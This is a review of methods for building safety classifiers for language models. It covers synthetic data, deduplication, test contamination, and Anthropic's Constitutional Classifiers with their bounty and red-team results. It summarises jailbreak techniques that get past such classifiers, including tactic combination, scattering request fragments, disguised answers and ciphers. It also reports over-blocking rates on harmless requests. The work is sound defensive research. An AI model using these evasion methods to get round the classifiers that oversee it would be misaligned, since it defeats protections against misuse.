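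$$10 \times 200 \times 2 \times 15 = 60{,}000$$

After a grading step, 46,623 dialogues remained, or 78% of the maximum. The model had instructions to avoid grey areas when it invented the scenarios. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the borderline cases where classifiers make most of their mistakes.

*BARRED* (2026) uses a language model to split the subject into dimensions along which examples can differ. The generator then produces examples that cover the different values of each dimension. When the team left out the splitting step, the quality of the training data fell.

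### Rejecting text that does not fit its cell

Even a model that doesn't refuse can produce text that differs from what the developer asked for. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), uncensored models rewrote 200 forum posts that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged as harmful. The same classifier flagged only 184 of the rewritten versions. If the other 16 had gone into a training set with their original labels, 8% of the "harmful" examples would have been harmless by that classifier's standard.

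When a check finds that a text doesn't match its label, the developer can discard, relabel or rewrite the text. Discarding takes the least work, but it removes disputed borderline cases along with the mistakes. Relabelling keeps the text but makes the corpus depend on the model that assigns the new label, as HarmAug's depends on Llama Guard 3. Rewriting keeps every cell full, but people have to do it. *BARRED* puts more effort into the check by having several models debate whether each example fits its label, and reports that this step was also necessary for good training data.

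### Removing duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find because a hash function such as SHA-256 turns each text into a short fingerprint, and identical texts have identical fingerprints. But one extra comma changes the fingerprint completely, so developers also look for near-copies, usually with a method called MinHash.

MinHash treats a text as the set of short word sequences that it contains. The similarity of two texts with sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

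$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two ten-word prompts that differ only in their last word have eight three-word sequences each and share seven, so $J = 7/9$, or 0.78. Computing $J$ for every pair in a corpus of 500,000 texts would take about 125 billion comparisons. MinHash instead applies a hash function to all the sequences in a text and keeps only the smallest value. Two texts have the same smallest value with probability $J$, so a developer can estimate $J$ from how often the values match over about a hundred hash functions. Locality-sensitive hashing then groups texts whose values match, and the developer compares only texts in the same group.

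MinHash compares wording, so it misses texts that express the same idea in different words. To find those, developers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a text encoder uses to represent meaning. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) used embeddings to group 105,438 jailbreak tactics, which GPT-4 had identified in real chat logs, into 5,688 clusters. The team compared the tactics' definitions because GPT-4 had often given the same tactic several names.

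Deduplication can also remove too much. A good hard negative is a benign example that closely resembles an attack, so a filter that compares the two may delete one of them. SingGuard-NSFA therefore deduplicated the risky examples and the benign ones separately.

### Translations and altered spellings

If the developer translates examples from only one label, a classifier can learn to use language as a shortcut. For example, when all the Swahili examples are attacks, it can learn to flag any Swahili text. To avoid this, Astroware translated both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages.

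SingGuard-NSFA covers 133 languages. Its developers translated every English example into Chinese and one other language chosen at random. For half of the examples, that language was one of 11 widely used ones, and for the other half, one of 120 with fewer speakers or less text online. The developers then had a model relabel the translations and discarded those whose label had changed. Each English text can appear in three languages, so the 935,405 user queries in the final corpus come from roughly a third as many English texts.

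A program is enough to produce altered spellings. Oblakov and colleagues changed existing Russian and English examples in eight ways, such as random capitals and transliteration, and gave each new version its original's label. One change imitated typing with the wrong keyboard layout. At first, the program that made this change in the training data handled a few letters differently from the one used for the test data, and the classifier missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in the keyboard-layout test. After the team matched the two programs and rebalanced the altered data, a new version of the classifier missed 12.5%. The two versions also differed in other ways, but the first result suggests that the earlier one had learned particular substitutions and could not generalise to slightly different ones.

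The finished classifier still flagged 5.3% of 450 benign requests in their original spelling and 13.9% of the altered versions, even though the corpus included altered spellings under both labels.

### WildGuardMix and its borrowed tactics

Many recent corpora contain or imitate WildGuardMix, which *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) assembled from four sources. Language models wrote the prompts or replies for about 87% of its 86,759 training examples. Another 11% came from safety datasets written by human annotators, and only 2% (1,888 prompts) came from logs of real chatbot conversations.

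Each synthetic prompt is either harmful or benign, and either plain or written as a jailbreak. To make the jailbreaks, the team used the method from *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. That paper filtered two large collections of chat logs down to about 16,850 harmful prompts that worked on a lightly protected model. It identified 35 tactics by hand in some 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for these tactics and new ones. For WildGuardMix, a model applied between two and seven randomly chosen tactics to each plain request. The team included benign requests so that the tactics alone would not give away the label.

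WildTeaming, which combines tactics at random, produced more varied attacks than PAIR, an older method in which a language model keeps revising an attack until it works. The two methods had similar success rates against the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna. PAIR found a working attack for 94.3% of 159 harmful requests, and WildTeaming for 93.1%. The developers then gave each method 30 attempts per request and measured how often it found one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks. The five rates averaged 59.5% for PAIR and 88.1% for WildTeaming.

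Rao and colleagues also retrained their classifier leaving out one data source at a time. Without the synthetic jailbreaks, F1 on the jailbreak-style prompts in their own test fell from 85.5 to 77.1. Without the 1,888 logged prompts, which made up only 2% of the data, F1 fell by just 0.2 points on their own test but by 10.3 on ToxicChat, which consists of real conversations. 0DIN found a similarly large effect when it removed its threat feed. Removing the plain synthetic prompts lowered the average F1 on public tests from 86.1 to 83.6 but raised F1 on Rao and colleagues' own test from 88.9 to 89.8, although they call every source essential.

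### A worked example: HiveTraceGuard-Pro

In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues released HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier for Russian and English. Its corpus has 464,092 rows, each a user message or an assistant reply. About 60% of the rows are in Russian and 41% are unsafe.

| Origin | Rows | Share | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text from language models | 5,300 | 1.1% | The cell, before generation |
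| Mechanical alterations of existing rows | 47,421 | 10.2% | The original row |
| Harmful seeds placed in known attack templates | 19,398 | 4.2% | The seed |
| Other rows, mostly from existing datasets and translations | 391,973 | 84.5% | Existing labels, or one decision for a whole source |

An uncensored 35-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 4,700 of the new rows, which are contrasting harmful and benign examples. The other 600 rows continue role-play conversations. An uncensored 9-billion-parameter model wrote the harmful continuations, and an ordinary aligned 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote the benign ones. This saves the larger model for the text that needs it. Because different models wrote the harmful and benign continuations, a classifier could learn to tell the models' styles apart, but 600 rows are unlikely to matter much in a corpus of this size.

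The team fixed the label of each cell before generating anything. It then added one of 84 wrappers to each role-play row. Of these wrappers, 78 appear with both labels, which keeps a classifier from learning most of them as shortcuts to the label. An automatic validator checked each text without regard to its cell and rejected empty output, refusals and anything else that did not fit. People revised the rejected texts and ran them through the validator again. No text changed its label at this stage, which preserved the planned balance between harmful and benign examples.

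The figure of 1.1% understates how much of the corpus came from language models. About 38,000 other rows carry a "synthetic" tag from their source datasets. The team also used WildGuardMix and a Russian translation of it, and lists the English version as real data, although language models wrote most of it.

Inheriting labels takes little work, but it leaves only 18% of the unsafe rows in one of the 14 harm categories that the team reports. For most of the corpus, the team could therefore balance only safe rows against unsafe ones. The categories also vary widely in size, with 7,621 rows for cybercrime and 31 for Nazi propaganda. The classifier still reached an F1 of 0.925 on requests in the test category for fascism, perhaps because some of the uncategorised rows cover the subject.

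### Overlap with the tests

The team compared candidate rows with its four internal test sets and removed those that overlapped. It first checked for matching four-character sequences, which removed 92 to 96% of the candidates, presumably because such short sequences occur in almost any text. The team then switched to three-word sequences. For most of the corpus, however, the final rule removed only exact copies of messages with at least 40 characters and marked near-copies for review, because a stricter rule had removed too many benign examples that shared a topic with a harmful one.

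After training, the team searched the whole corpus again for text from the tests and found a good deal of it.

| Test | Items that overlap | Score on the full test | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | At least 27.1% | Recall 0.999 | Changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts (English) | 21.3% | F1 0.823 | 0.823 without exact copies, 0.809 after the strictest cut |
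| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall 0.806 | 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 0.51 | Changes by at most 0.017 |

Aegis 2.0 was one of the four sets the team had tried to exclude, so the removal rule missed a lot. The Russian injection test was not one of the four, and the team had taken training data from the public repository behind it.

The overlap seems to have inflated the Aegis 2.0 score only slightly. F1 fell by 0.014 when the team removed every item that shared at least half of its word sequences with a training text, and some of that drop may come from the change in the mix of items. The Russian injection score is harder to interpret. The classifier missed only 4 of 4,417 attacks, so removing items could hardly change the score. The remaining items still come from a repository that supplied training data, and they probably resemble that data in style. Oblakov and colleagues say that the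 0.999 is not an independent estimate of how well the classifier generalises. The test also contains no benign prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 1.

The classifier's recall on an English translation of the same test was 0.88. The search found an overlap of only 0.07% for this version, but it cannot match a Russian training text with its English translation, so the translated test is not necessarily a cleaner measure. The gap in recall between the two languages does not prove that the classifier memorised the Russian version, because an unrelated classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had a larger gap (0.73 in English and 0.89 in Russian).

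The most useful check is a small Russian test that the team set aside before development and used once, on the finished classifier. The classifier missed 14 of 156 attacks (9%), including 12 of the 120 jailbreaks but none of the 22 prompt injections. It also wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 harmless assistant replies (56%), compared with 4.3% in the team's main development test. Even this test may overlap with the corpus, because the team left it out of the final search for overlap.

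The choice of tests also affects the ranking. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third among 35 classifiers across 19 groups of tests, but fifth without the three groups that the team built.

### SingGuard-NSFA: generating everything

The SingGuard-NSFA developers, at Ant Group, generated their whole corpus. They worked in four stages.

1. Each of the 74 models wrote its pairs of risky and benign examples for every kind of risk. With 160 kinds of risky query, that makes up to 11,840 separate requests.
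2. The developers picked at most one risky example for each combination of model and risk, and showed it to the models as a seed for further pairs. This stage can produce millions of texts. They kept about 1,000 for each kind of risk, in equal numbers from each model as far as possible.
3. A translation model produced the versions in other languages.
4. A model with 397 billion parameters labelled every remaining text again, and the developers discarded any text on which it disagreed with the existing label.

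After each of the first three stages, a smaller model with 122 billion parameters also labelled the texts. The developers dropped texts whose new label differed from the intended one, along with near-copies and texts that only repeated the instructions. Both labelling models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The finished corpus has 935,405 user queries and 274,034 agent replies.

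The developers built their tests using the same four stages with different instructions and risk descriptions, and seven models voted on each label. They removed any test item that was nearly identical to a training example. This prevents the kind of copying that Oblakov and colleagues found, but the test text still comes from the same process as the training data. The developers therefore made a second test from 562 examples in five public datasets, which grew to 3,435 with translations. Their largest classifier had a precision of 95.3% on their own test of user queries and 85.8% on the test from public datasets, while recall stayed near 98%.

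They also trained classifiers on the first and second rounds of generation separately. Combining the two rounds nearly doubled the number of queries, from 484,862 in the first round to 935,405. Removing near-copies between the rounds eliminated only about 600 texts, so the second round's wording was almost entirely new. On the outside test, however, the combined corpus beat the better of the two rounds by 0.84 points of F1 for the smallest classifier and 0.09 for the next smallest, and it did slightly worse for the two largest.

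## How does Anthropic train classifiers from written rules and a model that does not refuse?

Anthropic also generates its attacks, but it starts from a short list of written rules and uses a helpful-only model as the generator. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on nearly every harmful request in a subject. A novice trying to make a chemical weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that works once or twice is much less dangerous than one that works every time.

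The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the assistant's reply as the assistant writes it.

### The written rules

Anthropic calls the list of rules a constitution. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its harmful part lists activities such as acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting round the checks on buying them. The harmless part is longer and has three groups:

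- ordinary chemistry, such as school experiments, cooking and batteries
- harmful subjects other than chemistry, such as forging identity cards
- harmless subjects other than chemistry, such as gardening

The second group is there because this classifier has only one job, so it should let a request about forgery through and leave it to the assistant's safety training. Some of the harmless rules, such as those on purifying natural gas or scaling up farm production, share vocabulary with the harmful ones. Examples written from these rules serve as hard negatives, which presumably stop the classifier from flagging every text about purification.

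To change what the classifiers block, Anthropic edits the rules, generates new data and retrains the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues did this when they switched from rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to the narrower chemical rules.

### From rules to examples

1. The helpful-only model writes queries that cover all the categories in the rules.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each query.
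3. Another language model filters out the occasional refusal.
4. Further steps translate and rephrase the texts, vary the system prompt and apply known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, and so the label.

The training data also includes a fixed set of ordinary queries to reduce false positives. According to Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a contractor produced these queries. Anthropic did not use its customers' conversations for this purpose. Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of the method for security reasons, so outsiders cannot rebuild the dataset exactly.

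### Automated red teaming

The helpful-only model can also generate new attacks. It receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden query from the synthetic data, then outlines a conversation in stages and fills in each one. This produces longer and more complex attacks than writing everything at once. The team runs each attack against a target system, and helpful-only models judge whether the reply is a refusal and whether it is harmful. Successful attacks serve as examples for later attempts.

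At first, many attacks labeled successful drew a harmful reply that did not answer the forbidden query. Training on these attacks made the classifiers worse and led them to flag more harmless prompts. The team then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each reply with the helpful-only model's answer to the same query without the attack. They kept the attack only if the two answers shared enough information. This test is stricter than asking whether a text looks like an attack, but it requires a target to attack and a helpful-only model to supply the reference answer.

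The team balanced these attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless conversations on the same subjects, for example about whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the two groups made up less than 2% of the training examples.

Sharma and colleagues say that data from automated red teaming improved their classifiers for CBRN weapons. They left this data out of the later chemical classifiers because the harmless conversations were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. They give no figures for either finding, so the value of adding this data is uncertain.

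### Training the two classifiers

The input classifier reads the whole input inside a template that describes the task, then predicts the next word of a sentence stating whether the input is harmful. It also learns to flag any attempt to set up a code or cipher with the assistant, regardless of the message's content. Otherwise, a user could have the assistant reply in a form that the output classifier cannot read.

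The output classifier gives a score after every token, so the application can stop a reply partway through. Only the complete reply has a label, however, so the classifier must learn to predict from the beginning of a reply whether the whole will be harmful. Its loss for a reply of $T$ tokens is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

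Here $y$ is the label of the whole reply, $p_t$ is the estimated probability of harm after $t$ tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the cross-entropy between them. The regulariser $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual loss for predicting the next token.

The application cannot take back a decision to stop, so the highest score so far matters more than the current one. Training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in the reply then affects each update. The team therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

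$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{u \le t} s_u$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the score at token $t$, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, then $p_3$ is 0.2 at the start of training, 0.45 when $\omega$ is 0.5, and 0.7 at the end.

In a direct comparison, predicting a word worked better than this scoring method for both classifiers. The team still used scores for the output classifier because scores made it simpler to check a reply token by token.

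### Three versions of the 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues report results for three versions of the system, and the best-known figures come from different ones.

| | Prototype | Improved CBRN version | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned into classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Data from automated red teaming | Yes | Yes | No |
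| Main test | Attacks by 183 people | Replay of attacks on the prototype | Synthetic jailbreaks |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% false positives | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

Human red teamers tested the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours red teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The paper therefore gives the total as more than 3,000 hours.

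A language model graded each answer against a list of points that the helpful-only model usually made. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as an average helpful-only answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Many of the highest scores came from very long answers, or from questions reworded until they were nearly harmless, so the grader probably overstated how much useful information the attackers got. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

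This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but no company could sell an assistant that refuses 44% of its users' requests. The improved CBRN version comes closer to being usable. The team replayed a random 10% of the red-teamers' prompts against several setups. The helpful-only model gave a passing answer to about 16%, and ordinary Claude to 14%. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The improved version did better still, but the red-teamers had designed their attacks for the prototype and could not adapt them to the new classifiers.

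### The synthetic test: 86% and 4.4%

For the chemical-weapons version, the team built jailbreaks by combining components from published attacks, internal red teaming and text changes such as ciphers and translation. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Adding classifiers to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's announcement reports 10,000 prompts, while the paper describes a held-out set of 5,681 whose components and text changes are not in the training data.

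The classifiers may perform worse in practice than in this test, for two reasons. The team chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. The test also used prompts fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep trying.

The 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to about 19 more refusals, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for harmless chemistry conversations. Among 1,000 of these from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier exam. Running the classifiers increased the computation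 needed by an estimated 23.7%.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers that covered chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Of 13,960 users, 339 passed at least one question, and these 339 spent a combined 3,700 hours or so on the task. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

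The demonstration took about as much effort as the earlier bounty but had a different outcome. The two are hard to compare because their classifiers, questions and rules differed. Participants also learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but in normal use it could have retrained them or investigated users who kept triggering them.

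The grader was an aligned Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, including 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. An aligned model's refusals can therefore affect a classifier's evaluation as well as its training data.

### Which parts of the data matter?

Sharma and colleagues retrained the chemical classifiers with parts of the training data removed. Including the data written from the harmless rules improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the contractor's ordinary queries were in the training set either way. Removing any one of the three harmless groups also made the classifiers worse. Harmless examples probably help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. A classifier that has seen few harmless chemistry questions gives them high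 scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more attacks then fall below it.

Larger training sets caught substantially more attacks at the same false positive rate. Using a larger classifier also helped, and adding more kinds of text change generally did too. Classifiers that started from a base model did better than those that started from an aligned or helpful-only model. The team thinks that earlier training on what counts as harmful interferes with the narrower definition in the rules. A helpful-only model may therefore be a poor starting point for a classifier even if it is good at generating the training data.

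None of these experiments replaced the helpful-only generator with an aligned one, or the synthetic attacks with the same number of human-written ones. They show that more data of this kind helps, but not how much of the benefit depends on using a model that does not refuse.

### Constitutional Classifiers++: reading both sides

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which describes a successor that needs less compute. The new system keeps the synthetic training data and mostly changes how the classifiers work together.

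Further testing had shown that the original design was vulnerable to two kinds of attack. One scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and had the assistant reassemble them. The other had the assistant disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Such attacks can also make the assistant less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in a difficult subset of GPQA without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker might find a method that reduces accuracy less.

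The team replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation before it. The team needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well as an exchange classifier. But a larger model now had to check every reply, so compute use rose by 50%.

To reduce compute, the next version used two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computation. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which on its own used three times less.

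### Replacing the first stage with a probe

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. Like Fomin's probes, it reads the assistant's activations, but it takes them from every layer and scores every token. Training it to score every token is difficult for the same reason as with the output classifier: each conversation has only one label. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 50%.

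Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They first averaged the probe's raw score over the last $M = 16$ tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. With $\bar{z}_t$ as the averaged score, they then weighted the loss at each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

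The constant $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore rate the harmless opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless conversation, a single high score dominates the loss, which is appropriate because one high score is enough to stop a reply.

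The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not gone into the training data. It did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a separate language model, and needed almost no extra computation, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either score alone or combining two separate language models, because the probe and the language model tended to make different mistakes.

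In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%).

### How much safer and cheaper is it?

Red-teamers attacked all four designs, trying to get answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

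| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

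Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of one. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a difference that large in the final system's favour would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. The designs also protected different Claude models, and from the third design onwards the team changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes.

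Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. That compares it with the 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals in the 2025 paper, which came from a small sample and a different set of rules. The team's rebuilt version of the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured the 0.05% during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This includes any correct flags, so the share of harmless requests affected may be lower.

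### What did outsiders check?

Anthropic produced all the figures for cost, refusals and synthetic tests. Outsiders carried out most of the attacks, but Anthropic chose the questions, built the grader and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. No participant in the final system's bounty found one in about 1,700 hours.

The most informative outside result is in a footnote about the two-stage cascade. Participants in that system's bounty had found no jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty with no winner is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions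 of the system, but don't say who found the universal jailbreaks or whether the same experts attacked the final version.

### What the classifiers cover in 2026

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers well beyond weapons. In June, it released one model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has some of these lifted. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable's classifiers also flag requests about chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distilling Claude into another model. Fable can refuse a flagged request or pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released in September, describes the same two forms.

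Anthropic seems to have applied the design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* to cybersecurity as well. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says Claude Opus 5 uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained language model. These safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic applies the same protections to Opus 5 as to Opus 4.8.

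False positives are a bigger problem in these areas because legitimate research closely resembles misuse. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, notes that the share of tasks that triggered the classifiers on one coding benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology. According to Anthropic's figures in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), Fable 5.2, released by November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than version 5.1, with 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks cannot confirm this because it would also fall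 if the classifiers missed more attacks.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic that a company sends through them. In August, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged messages with its models for 11 months without the bioweapon classifiers running (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

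## Where do the benign examples come from?

Anthropic gets its benign examples from written rules and a contractor. Other developers take them from public chat logs, hire people to write them, or generate them with a language model. The choice of source largely determines how often a classifier blocks harmless requests.

### Why the benign class decides the false positive rate

The false positive rate counts only benign texts, so the attacks in a test don't affect it. The benign examples in the training data train a classifier to give low scores. If they leave out some kind of harmless text, the classifier gets no training to score that kind low. *Confidently Wrong* describes an extreme case, an early experiment in which a detector trained on direct prompts flagged nearly every harmless document from outside that domain.

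A false positive rate depends on both the classifier and the benign test set. Datta and Rajasekar, who developed the model Raudra, ran the same classifiers on several benign sets.

| Source of benign texts | Number | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | GPT-4o | Raudra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (real chats) | 9,961 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| JavelinBench (their own hard cases) | 2,819 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
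| BIPIA (an indirect-injection benchmark) | 58 | 0% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| ImprovedLLM (another team's training data) | 14,375 | 52.4% | 53.0% | 0.9% |

Prompt Guard 2 looks excellent on three of these sets and unusable on the fourth. GPT-4o also flagged half of the fourth set, so some of the prompts labeled "benign" in it may be ones that other developers would call attacks.

### Four sources compared

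| Source | Cost | Realism | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged or public conversations | Low for public sets; private logs need privacy review and labelling | Highest, if the logs come from a similar application | Attacks hidden among the benign texts |
| Paid writers | Highest per example | Natural wording, but writers guess what users will ask | Unusual requests are missing |
| Aligned models | Lowest per example | Cleaner and more uniform than real prompts | Most texts are too easy |
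| Benign rewrites of harmful prompts | Generation, plus a check of every text | Rare in live traffic, but close to real attacks | The rewrite is still harmful |

Public collections often contain mistakes. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight apparent false positives and found that one "benign" record openly asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. Developers can filter out such records, but a strict filter also removes useful examples. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) dropped every logged conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 1% for toxicity. Its classifier detects only prompt injections, so a harmful request without an injection is benign by the paper's definition. The filter removed such requests from the data, but live traffic will still contain them.

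Jacob and colleagues also measured the effect of adding ordinary conversations to the training data. They trained one classifier on chat prompts and text from applications, and another on application text alone, then set each one's threshold on application text. At the strictest threshold, adding chats reduced the share of harmless chat prompts flagged from 0.32% to 0.06%, but it also reduced the share of injections caught from 70.9% to 53.7%. They report that results at such low false positive rates vary with how they split the data, so the exact size of this trade-off is uncertain.

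Paying people is expensive even if they only label text. For Granite Guardian, IBM had three people label each of about 10,000 prompt-reply pairs. Writing new prompts takes longer than labelling, so developers tend to reserve people for difficult cases. Datta and Rajasekar, for example, had annotators write borderline prompts of the kind that existing classifiers wrongly flag.

### Hard negatives

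Suppose a student asks how an extremist movement recruited members in the 1930s, and another user asks for a new recruitment leaflet in the movement's voice. Both prompts name the movement, but only the second asks for propaganda. If the benign examples are all about recipes and spreadsheets, a classifier can separate the classes by the movement's name alone. Adding the student's question as a benign example makes the name a poor predictor, so the classifier has to rely on what the user is asking for.

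Padhi and colleagues generated prompts like the student's for Granite Guardian in 2024. They took ten categories from earlier research on harmless prompts that look harmful:

- words with a second, harmless meaning, as when a tennis player asks how to smash a ball
- figurative language
- safe targets
- safe contexts
- definitions
- historical events
- real discrimination against an invented group
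- nonsensical discrimination against a real group
- privacy questions about public figures
- privacy questions about fictional characters

Two Mixtral models wrote five prompts at a time from a category, its description and examples. Three models then replied to three versions of each prompt: the original, one with a note urging them to comply, and one with a note urging them to refuse. The training data could therefore include both answers and refusals to the same harmless question. This method needs few resources and no uncensored model, but it covers only the kinds of confusion in the list of categories.

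JavelinGuard, from June 2025, uses 120,021 training examples, of which 75,250 (63%) are safe. Datta and Rajasekar combined public datasets with prompts from automated tools and borderline cases from their annotators, but don't say how many safe examples came from each. Raudra, the most accurate of their classifiers, wrongly flagged an average of 5.2% of prompts across four all-benign tests. Three of these tests come from a project that also supplied some of the training data, so the average may understate Raudra's error rate on unfamiliar prompts. The 22.4% in the table above, from only 58 texts, suggests that the mixture worked better for chat prompts than for documents.

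### Turning an attack into a benign example

HiveTraceGuard-Pro and SingGuard-NSFA use contrasting pairs of harmful and harmless texts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measured how closely matched examples affect linear probes trained on six open models to detect injections in the tool output an agent reads. In the usual training data, all the benign examples come from other moments in attacked runs, so a probe can learn when attacks tend to arrive or how long the text is. Seven numbers describing position and length, without the text itself, were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

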